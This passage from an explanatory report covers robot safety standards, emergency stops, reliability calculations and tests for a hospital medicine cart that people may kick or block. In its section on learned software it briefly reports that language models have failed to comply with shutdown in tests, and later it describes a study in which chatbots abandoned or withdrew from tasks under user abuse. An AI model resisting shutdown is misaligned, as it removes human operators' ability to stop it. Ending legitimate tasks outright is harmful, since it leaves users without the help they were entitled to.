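That last requirement is especially important for a robot that people kick. Suppose a cart has two contact sensors, either of which can stop it. Each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the cart tests both every 24 hours. If λ is the failure rate of one sensor and T is the time between tests, the rate at which both fail before a test finds the first fault is roughly

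λ²T = (0.00001)² × 24 = 2.4 in a billion per hour

This is better than level e requires. But if 5 percent of failures disable both sensors together, perhaps because they share a cable, these shared failures alone occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.00001, or 5 in 10 million, per hour. The pair then only reaches level d. A hard kick could break both sensors at once, so they should be in different places with separate wiring.

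These figures are another reason the stop should not depend on software that judges intent. If something hits a cart once every ten hours, and the cart's software wrongly dismisses 1 percent of those contacts as harmless, the cart fails to stop about once in 1,000 hours. That is 1,000 times the highest rate that level d allows. The standards treat misclassification and broken hardware differently, but both can cause the same injury. *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) recommends pairing AI perception with a simpler safety system that behaves predictably even when the AI is wrong. Sharif is a founder of 3Laws, which has a commercial interest in new approaches to robot safety, but the calculation above supports his recommendation.

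### Which standard covers which robot

Standards divide robots by where they work and how they move, so the same kick can fall under different documents.

| Standard | Robots it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Places open to the public, healthcare, lifting people | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical uses | 2014 edition current, final draft of its replacement awaiting approval |
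| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots | Robots that must balance actively | Published in 2023 |
| UL 3300 | Service, information, education and entertainment robots | Hazards of the product's non-robotic functions | 2024 edition |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Places open to the public, robots that people wear or ride | Committee draft |

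No row exactly fits a hospital medicine cart. ISO (2025) excludes healthcare robots from ISO 10218, although OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes that designers may apply that standard's safety principles to other kinds of robot. ISO 13482 is probably the closest match, provided the cart is not a medical device. Its revision fits better, because ISO has widened the title from personal care robots to service robots in general. An earlier draft, CEN's *prEN ISO 13482*, contained no requirements for service robots that travel in road traffic or carry people, which would leave gaps for pavement robots and patient lifters.

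The standards also differ on stopping. ISO 10218 requires industrial robots to have both an emergency stop and a protective stop. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* reports that it also allows a stop with the power on, which the 2025 edition calls "monitored standstill". ISO 13482 accepts slowing down and other responses besides stopping. ISO 3691-4 concentrates on detecting people in a driverless truck's path, and requires performance level d for that function.

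UL 3300 applies to robots in places such as restaurants, grocery stores and banks. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, says a robot must not endanger people or its surroundings in normal use or foreseeable misuse. OSHA added UL 3300 to its list of recognised test standards on 31 December 2025, according to UL Solutions' *Navigate robotics compliance standards and regulations*. American employers can therefore ask for a robot that an approved laboratory has tested to UL 3300.

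None of these standards mentions kicking, shoving or blocking a robot in its published scope. They cover physical attacks, if at all, as foreseeable misuse. The 2020 forerunner of UL 3300 came closest to an explicit mention, as it dealt with "external manipulation", according to UL (2020).

Digital attacks get much more attention than physical ones. ISO 10218 now includes cybersecurity requirements, and in February 2026 the testing company SGS confirmed that a series of robot arms from the Chinese maker DOBOT met them. The assessment covered threat modelling, access control and secure software updates. Manufacturers can therefore follow a detailed procedure for hacking, but have to work out for themselves how to deal with physical attacks.

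### Balancing robots and China's humanoid standards

Robots that fall over when they lose power have no international safety standard of their own yet. BSI's proposal for such a standard, *ISO/NP 25785-1*, explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

By mid-2026, ISO had begun consulting its members on the committee draft of ISO 25785-1. The draft covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced. It deals with intended use and specified kinds of reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The restaurant in California and the tourist attraction in Xinjiang would be outside its scope.

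The next version, a draft International Standard, needs approval from at least 75 percent of the national members that vote, and a final draft must then pass a second vote at the same threshold, according to ISO (2026). Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, gave a publication target of around May 2028 and said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. A European version is also being prepared, and the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026) links it to the Machinery Regulation.

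On 28 February 2026, China's industry ministry presented a system of standards for humanoid robots and other robots with AI. Robot Today calls it the first of its kind and reports that the safety and ethics section includes "human-priority" rules for machines in public or shared spaces. Such a rule would fit well with a ban on retaliation, but it wouldn't determine whether a robot under attack should stop, kneel or walk away.

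The February system seems to be more of a framework than a finished set of technical rules. In August the same ministry published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover testing, safety governance, ethics and a unique identifier for each robot. An identifier could help investigators identify which machine hurt somebody and who was responsible for it. The public could comment on the draft until 23 September.

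Until these projects produce detailed requirements, makers of humanoid robots for public spaces have to build their own safety cases from general standards. Customers may find those cases hard to judge.

### What European law will require

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gives that date after an amendment entered into force in July 2026. The Regulation is binding on anyone who sells machinery in the European Union, unlike a standard, which a manufacturer may choose not to follow.

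It requires a machine to cut the energy supply to its motors after a normal stop. An operational stop can leave them powered if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible, "without creating additional risks", and where necessary trigger protective movements.

These conditions do not require every machine to cut its power when something goes wrong. A power cut that dropped a humanoid onto a bystander would create an additional risk, while kneeling before the power is cut could qualify as a protective movement. The Regulation also requires that a power or network failure create no hazard and that the machine not drop anything it is holding.

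Separate rules, rather than the stop conditions above, apply to a machine's travel. A self-propelled machine must be able to slow down, stop and stay still safely at every speed, load and slope its manufacturer allows for. An autonomous mobile machine must also work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. A cart's wheels and a robot arm mounted on it could therefore come under different stopping rules.

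A machine may generally restart after a stop only when someone deliberately operates a control, but one in automatic mode may restart by itself if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A delivery robot that waits for a curious pedestrian to leave and then sets off again could meet this condition, but the Cruise car that moved off with a woman underneath it would not have met it.

The European Union also restricts remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machinery to stopping it, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through its cameras, and its protective devices must be working. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active, so a cart would have to stop if a kick broke its radio.

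One clause of the European Union's Regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The introductory recitals describe malicious third parties as one of the risks of new digital technologies, which suggests that the lawmakers had hackers in mind. A court might still apply the clause to somebody who kicks a robot to make it fall on a child. In either case, the clause is meant to protect people, so a robot that breaks harmlessly could comply.

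The rules on machine learning give manufacturers another reason to keep the stop simple. If software that continues to learn performs a safety function, the manufacturer must go through a stricter approval procedure. The machine must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, so that authorities can check whether it complies. Such records could help to settle disputes like those over the Xinjiang kick, although the Regulation does not give the injured person access to them. According to EUROGIP, the July amendment requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

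The Regulation excludes most motor vehicles, including robotaxis. Pavement robots are a harder case because the recitals include road transport that no other specific European law covers, but exclude risks from travelling on public roads. The Regulation could therefore cover a delivery robot's lid while national traffic law governed its behaviour at a crossing.

### A sample specification for the hospital robot

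The following specification is for a wheeled medicine cart that has no arms, weighs 136 kg and moves at up to 0.7 m/s. The numbers are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify each one in its risk assessment.

The cart stops after any contact with its bumper, or after any jolt or push above the manufacturer's threshold. It also stops if someone covers a camera or presses the emergency stop, or if it loses its connection to the hospital's server for 10 seconds. It does not try to judge whether a contact was deliberate.

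When a stop is triggered, the cart starts braking within 0.1 seconds and comes to rest within 0.2 m. This is a category 1 (controlled) stop, which falls back to category 0 (an immediate power cut) if the wheels do not slow as expected. A separate battery runs the computer, cameras, radio and drawer lock for at least two hours. Anyone can free the wheels by holding down a handle, for example to get the cart off a trapped foot, but the wheels lock again when the person lets go. The contact stop, the brakes and the protection against an unexpected restart must all reach Performance Level d.

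What the cart does next depends on the phase of its task.

| Phase | Action after the stop | First alert |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, in the pharmacy | Stay still, and switch off if nobody needs the cart | Pharmacy |
| Carrying medicine in a corridor | Stay still with the drawer locked | Ward and pharmacy |
| In the doorway of a lift | Stay still until a person confirms that nobody is caught, then roll 1 m clear at 0.3 m/s | Remote operator and nearby staff |
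| At the ward with the drawer open | Keep the wheels locked and the drawer open until the nurse has finished | Ward |

If the cart is in the lift doorway and the remote operator doesn't answer within 15 seconds, the cart says aloud that people can move it by hand, so that a resuscitation team doesn't have to wait for a network connection.

The cart sends an alert with a camera image and details of its location and cargo after a hard blow or any stop longer than 60 seconds. This includes stops caused by somebody blocking the cart without touching it. If nobody on the ward acknowledges the alert within 2 minutes, the hospital's system telephones the ward. After 5 minutes without an answer, the pharmacy starts preparing another dose. In the earlier example of a dose needed within 40 minutes, this leaves 10 minutes to spare. The server raises the same alert if it loses contact with the cart.

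**Restart.** Who can restart the cart depends on why it stopped.

| Cause of the stop | Who may restart it | What they must check first |
|---|---|---|
| One light touch | The cart itself | The area has been clear for 5 seconds, and the sensors and brakes pass a self-test |
| A hard blow | A remote operator | The same self-test, and a camera view all round and underneath the cart |
| A fall, a failed self-test or a blocked camera | A trained member of staff at the cart | The floor, the bodywork, the bumper and the brakes |
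| The emergency stop | A trained member of staff at the cart | Why somebody pressed it |

Releasing the emergency stop button does not restart the cart. A member of staff has to give a separate start command, as the Machinery Regulation requires. A remote operator who can't see under the cart has to send somebody to look.

The cart may restart itself twice in ten minutes. After a third contact it follows the rules for a hard blow, even if all three were light, because the cause could be a trapped person, a faulty sensor or someone stopping it on purpose. The ward gets an alert if the stops on one trip total more than 3 minutes, even if no single stop was long enough to trigger one. If the operator has already restarted the cart twice on the same trip, a member of staff collects the medicine, and the cart stays where it is, or where staff have pushed it, until someone has inspected it.

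The hospital also counts unexplained stops. If there are more than five in a week, an engineer must investigate the cart. Ward staff cannot lower its sensitivity, even if the stops become annoying. The manufacturer may change the threshold only after repeating the risk assessment.

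## How can the behaviour be tested?

The sample specification requires the hospital cart to stop within 0.2 m of a contact, alert the ward, and wait for the right person to restart it. An engineer can measure the stopping distance in an afternoon, but it takes longer to find out how the cart copes with a drunk visitor at night. Testers usually start with bench tests of individual parts and finish by reviewing records from carts already in use. The later tests are more realistic but harder to repeat.

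### Force, distance and broken parts

*Test Benches* describes how Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, has a real robot hit a certified device that measures the load. For robots that may touch people at work, that load must stay below the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. The institute also tests mobile robots on different surfaces, ramps and thresholds.

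Tests should include ramps, because a downward slope lengthens the stopping distance. A cart that brakes at 2 m/s² on the flat, after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, stops from 0.7 m/s in 0.19 m. On a downward slope of 1 in 12, gravity reduces that braking by about 0.8 m/s², and the cart needs 0.28 m. It would fail its specification unless it braked harder or went down the ramp at no more than about 0.58 m/s. The tester should also try the cart fully loaded, on a wet floor and with worn brakes.

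The force limits are harder to apply to a cart or a humanoid. In the IEEE study group's 2025 report, Prather, Keller and their co-authors note that ISO/TS 15066 covers single arms on fixed or stable bases, in planned work with people, and that random contact with bystanders is generally outside its scope. Nobody yet knows what the limits should be for humanoids. ISO's *Robotics — Performance test methods for components of service robots*, still a committee draft, is closer to what a cart needs because it includes soft outer covers that detect contact and absorb shock. Even a good force reading shows only the load on the instrument, not whether a frail patient would have stayed on their feet.

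Engineers also cause faults in the robot on purpose, a method called fault injection. They unplug the bumper, cut one of its wires, freeze the main computer or drain the battery, and check that the robot still stops. This is the best way to find out whether the fallbacks work, but it only covers faults that somebody thought of, and it doesn't measure how often they occur. A kick can easily cause two faults at once, but testing combinations soon becomes unmanageable, since 40 possible faults make 780 pairs.

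### Calibrated kicks

For decades, researchers tested legged robots by pushing and kicking them, poking them with hockey sticks and throwing yoga balls at them. Nobody can kick two robots in exactly the same way, so these tests don't allow a fair comparison. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead using a machine from car-safety and helmet research that drives a weight in a straight line with compressed air. In the paper's tests, the speed of a 6.4 kg weight stayed within 0.1 m/s of the value expected from the air pressure.

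Researchers hit Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, 36 times from the front while it walked on the spot under three control programs. The best program kept it standing after a blow of 26.4 kg·m/s, roughly the average for an Olympic boxer's straight punch. If a robot absorbed all that momentum and moved freely, a humanoid of average mass (66 kg) would start moving at 0.4 m/s and a 136 kg cart at 0.2 m/s.

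Digit sometimes fell after one impact but recovered from a harder one. Under one program, it fell after an impact at 3.89 m/s and recovered from one at 4.23 m/s. Under another, it recovered at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s. A walking robot is in a slightly different position at each impact, with one foot or the other in the air, and Weng and colleagues think it would be unfair to test it only at a chosen moment in its stride.

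A single pass near the limit is very weak evidence that a robot will stay upright. Suppose a robot falls in 20 percent of blows at a given strength. It has a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of staying upright through three blows in a row, and the tester needs 14 blows to bring the chance of seeing no falls below 5 percent. A useful test estimates the fall rate at each strength, which takes more than three or four blows.

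Weng and colleagues also argue that a test should fix the momentum of the blow rather than its force. Force depends on how long the contact lasts, which depends partly on the robot. A blow of 26.4 kg·m/s averages 1,320 newtons if the robot stops the weight in 20 milliseconds, but 528 newtons if it yields and takes 50 milliseconds. If the test required 1,320 newtons, the tester would have to hit the yielding robot much harder.

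These tests used foam at the point of impact and an overhead rail that kept Digit from reaching the floor. They can show how likely the robot is to lose its balance, but not where it would land or what it would do to somebody standing there.

### Balance has no standard safety test yet

Prather, Keller and their co-authors sketch six stability tests for humanoids. Two cover walking and handling objects, and the other four are more directly relevant to abuse.

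| Test | What the tester does | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Pushes and pulls the robot while it holds a pose on flat, sloping or uneven ground | Largest force withstood, sway, time to regain balance |
| Load carrying | Gives it loads of different weight, size and balance | Largest load, margin of stability, falls, tasks completed |
| Fall recovery | Unbalances the robot or makes it fall | Success rate, time taken, impact forces, final pose |
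| Physical interaction | Has it hand something to a person or guide them | Contact forces, margin of stability, the person's ratings of comfort and safety |

None of the four examples for future standards has one person trying to bring the robot down while another stands next to it, but a committee could add that case.

The report's more serious finding is that no test method yet validates balance as a safety function. Performance Levels are based on the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which suits parts that wear out, such as relays. A humanoid can fall even when every part is working, because its balance also depends on its stance, the floor and the push. A success rate under stated conditions describes this better than an hourly failure rate. The report compares the problem with self-driving cars, whose makers already analyse hazards that arise even when nothing has failed.

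Tests can't cover every combination of task, floor and disturbance, and nobody has shown that a humanoid that does well on set tasks will do equally well at work. The IEEE group thinks the correlation between test results and performance at work is still meaningful, which seems fair, but a buyer would want to know how strong it is.

No ASTM, IEEE or ISO method issued so far in 2026 seems to fill this gap. The obvious candidate is ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), but ASTM still listed it as a work item early this year. ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* lists it as the subcommittee's only proposed standard and shows none in force. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* describes the IEEE study group's report as a roadmap rather than a standard.

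ISO and ASTM published robot test methods this year for purposes other than testing shutdown under attack. ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2026) measures how well leg-worn robots assist their wearers. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities* (2026) covers the dexterity of emergency robots.

Two new benchmarks for humanoids are more relevant here. According to The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026), the American standards institute NIST wants to measure a minimum set of walking and handling skills, and was still looking for participants in May. Fraunhofer IPA (2026) offers industry independent testing of humanoids, including their energy efficiency and data security. According to Computer & Automation's *Humanoid robots in the test*, its functional-safety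 tests are based where possible on ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066. Neither document covers balance, so the tests probably don't either.

### Actors, supervised trials and service records

Actors can do things that an impactor can't, such as covering a camera, arguing with the robot or coming back after the alarm has gone off. Staged abuse also shows whether the whole sequence works, from the robot's first stop to the nurse collecting the medicine. Some actors should follow a script so that testers can compare runs. Others should get only a goal, such as making the cart late without touching it, because they may find weaknesses that the scriptwriter missed.

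Tests with actors are poor evidence of how often real people attack robots or what makes them stop. Actors also know that somebody is supervising. Three of the pedestrians in Soni and Fox's crossing experiment took risks for that reason, and an actor might do the same, or might kick too gently for fear of damaging an expensive machine. Testers should not ask a patient with a walking frame to stumble on purpose, so that test needs a weighted dummy.

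In a supervised trial, the cart does real work while a trained person walks behind it with a remote emergency stop. The trial reveals needless stops, unanswered alerts and staff who have learned to shove the cart aside. It provides only weak evidence about rare failures. If something hits the cart once every ten hours, a month of ten-hour days produces about 30 contacts, and 30 correct stops only rule out a failure rate above roughly 10 percent. The supervisor's presence probably also prevents some of the abuse the trial is meant to study.

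Monitoring carts in service shows how they respond to real attackers at night. The manufacturer can record every contact, stop, alert and restart across the whole fleet, and look for a ward where stops are rising or a bumper that has stopped registering contacts. But a cart will not record a kick it fails to detect, so the hospital needs a second source, such as staff reports or a sample of corridor video. If staff report 12 kicks and the logs contain only nine of them, the cart may be missing a quarter. The sample is small, but the gap would justify an inspection.

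### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a cart has a chance p of failing to stop in any one trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a cart passes all 300 trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent, because a cart that failed once in every 100 blows would still pass all 300 about one time in 20. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and 300 kicks from the same machine to the same panel are not. They also provide little evidence about how the cart would respond to a kick on the other side.

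The same reasoning applies to operating time. If dangerous failures occur at a rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when T is about 3/λ. To show a rate below one in a million hours, the weaker end of Performance Level d, a manufacturer needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. One cart running continuously would take about 342 years. If it had one such failure, the manufacturer would need about 4.7 million hours in total.

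A fleet of 1,000 carts running ten hours a day would reach 3 million hours in 300 days. During that time, however, patients would share corridors with carts whose stop nobody had shown to be good enough. Changing the stop's software or hardware partway through would also make the earlier hours weaker evidence. An hour in which nobody touched the cart and it did not test itself provides little evidence, because a broken stop would have gone unnoticed.

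Manufacturers therefore have to get most of their evidence from the parts. A relay maker can put 100 relays on a bench and switch each one a million times, which no robot maker could do with whole carts. Suppose that in 10 million hours of operation the bumper switch fails dangerously twice on average, the safety controller once, and the relay that cuts the motors four times (these figures are invented). If any one of these failures disables the stop, the total rate is 7 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, which is within the range for level d.

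That sum is valid only if the makers' figures hold for a part that people kick and the design contains no mistakes. If an engineer wired the bumper to the wrong input, the stop will fail every time, however reliable the relay is. Engineers have to address such mistakes by reasoning about the design itself. For example, if the relay sits in the only line that feeds the motors, no command from the main computer can turn the wheels while the relay is open. An inspector can establish this from the wiring diagram and a few measurements, and it holds even for commands that no tester would think to send.

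### Keeping the stop independent of learned software

This kind of argument doesn't work if the stop depends on a learned controller, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on examples, because an inspector has no short diagram from which to work out what it will do in every case. Its mistakes recur in similar situations, unlike the random failures of a worn relay, and a hard kick may produce sensor readings that were rare in training. Prather, Keller and their co-authors say that increasingly complex balance software, including learned software, makes the risk from instability harder to understand. A retrained controller may also behave differently in tests that the old version passed.

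Language models have sometimes failed to comply with shutdown in software tests, although *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that in one study most of the failures came from one of the thirteen models.

A learned controller can still steer the cart, choose its route and decide when to slow down, but the stop should run through a separate, simple circuit that can override the controller. To check that circuit, the tester commands the wheels to drive forwards at full speed and presses the bumper. The wheels must stop even though the command continues. The tester then repeats this with the main computer frozen, then disconnected, then sending nonsense.

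The tester should next check how the circuit handles its own faults. If it has two channels, the tester disables one at a time, for example by bridging a relay's contacts to imitate a relay stuck shut. The other channel must still stop the cart, and the cart must not restart until somebody has repaired the fault. Connecting the two channels to each other shows whether the circuit detects a short between them. The tester should measure timing with a separate instrument, since the cart's own log may be affected by the same faults. The tester should also repeat the basic checks after the kick tests, in case a blow has damaged the wiring, and after any software update that could affect the stop.

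Humanoids can't have quite the same separation, because they need working balance software to come to a safe stop. An independent circuit could signal the robot to kneel, monitor how far it leans, and cut the power if it isn't down within a few seconds. But kneeling would still depend on the balance software, and if that failed, the power cut would drop the robot on whoever was beside it. Until there is an accepted way to validate balance, keeping people at a distance is more dependable protection, though it rules out much of what makers want humanoids to do.

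### Withdrawal and the unfinished task

"The robot stopped" is a poor test result, because it lumps together a cart that has gone dead and one that is calling the ward. Research on chatbots offers a better way to record what happened. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, gave eight AI models harmless tasks, such as fixing code or planning something, while a simulated user went from a neutral request, through frustration and insults, to sustained abuse over five messages. They scored each reply on separate points, which also work for the cart:

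| Label | In a chatbot's reply | In the hospital cart |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disengagement | Ends the task with no way to resume | Abandons the trip and gives nobody a way to continue it |
| Soft withdrawal | Steps back without ending things for good | Stops or retreats, and can resume |
| Continued availability | Offers further help | Answers staff, opens for them and accepts a restart |
| Task-related work | Contains some of the code, plan or text | Brings the medicine closer to the patient |
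| Boundary setting | Objects to the user's tone | Tells the person to stop |

Models often remained available without doing any work on the task. Each model had 48 escalating conversations. In the last reply, Claude Opus 4.8 always remained available but did task-related work in only eight conversations, while GPT-5.5 did some in 38. At the other extreme of availability, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the task outright in 24. Scoring only refusals would have hidden most of these differences.

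The experiment used only text, so its rates can't be used to predict how robots will behave. Testers should also add a label for whether the dose arrived, alongside whether the cart kept moving, because a stopped cart, unlike a chatbot that stops working, can still get the medicine delivered by calling a nurse. By this measure, a cart that parks itself, stays in contact and displays "ready to help" has failed if nobody fetches the drug.

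Guey and colleagues caution that a reply announcing the end of a conversation doesn't prove that the application closed it. Similarly, if the robot cart announces that it has called the ward, testers have to check that the ward's phone rang.

Automated judges' labels matched those of human coders fairly well for hard disengagement, with a score of 0.84 out of 1, but less well for soft withdrawal, with scores of 0.64 to 0.68. A cart's behaviour should be easier to label, because its logs record whether the radio was on and who restarted the motors.

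### Six tests for the hospital cart

The pass criteria below follow the sample specification. The cart carries a dummy dose in place of one that the patient needs within 40 minutes. All numbers are illustrative.

| Test | Injury | Needless stops | Task outcome | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kick.** An impactor hits each side, with the cart parked and moving | Stops within 0.2 m and stays upright | None in 100 crossings of a lift threshold | Drawer stays locked, ward gets the alert, dose arrives in time | Moves only after an operator has checked all round and underneath |
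| **Stumble.** A weighted dummy with a walking frame falls against the cart | Does not push the dummy or roll away from under it | None when a person with a frame walks past without touching it | After a light touch the cart finishes the trip, after a hard one staff do | Stays still while the dummy is touching it |
| **Blocked path.** An actor stands in front for 30 seconds, then for 90 | Never touches the actor | None for a person standing well clear of its route | No alert in the short run, one after 60 seconds in the long run | Sets off once the way has been clear for 5 seconds |
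| **Repeated provocation.** An actor touches the cart three times in ten minutes, then again after each restart | Never drives at the actor | The first two light touches need no human restart | Staff collect the dose if the cart stops again after two operator restarts | Waits for an operator after the third touch, and finally for an inspection |
| **Attack during handover.** An actor shoves the cart while a dummy hand is in the drawer | Wheels stay locked and the drawer does not close | A nurse's normal pull on the drawer raises no alarm | The nurse gets the medicine, and none goes missing | Leaves only after the nurse has finished and the cart has passed its checks |
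| **Restart.** A tester releases the emergency stop with a dummy foot under the cart | No movement at all | With nothing wrong, it starts at the first valid command | The ward's alert stays open until somebody deals with the dose | Needs a separate start command from trained staff at the cart |

A cart that fails in the injury column should fail the whole test, however well it does elsewhere. Some tradeoffs are acceptable in the other columns. For example, a hospital might accept a few more needless stops to get a bumper that detects lighter contacts, as long as the doses still arrive.

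If the testers run each test 50 times and the cart passes all 300 runs, they can claim a failure rate below about 1 percent only for that mix of tests. For the stumble alone, the 50 clean runs support a rate below about 6 percent. It would make sense to use more of the runs for stumbles and restarts, where a failure is most likely to hurt somebody.

The handover test would probably expose a weakness in the specification itself. The cart keeps its drawer open until the nurse has finished, so it can't trap her hand. An actor who shoves her aside can then reach in and take everything. Closing the drawer faster would put her fingers at risk again. A better remedy is to divide the drawer into locked compartments and open only the one that holds her patient's dose.
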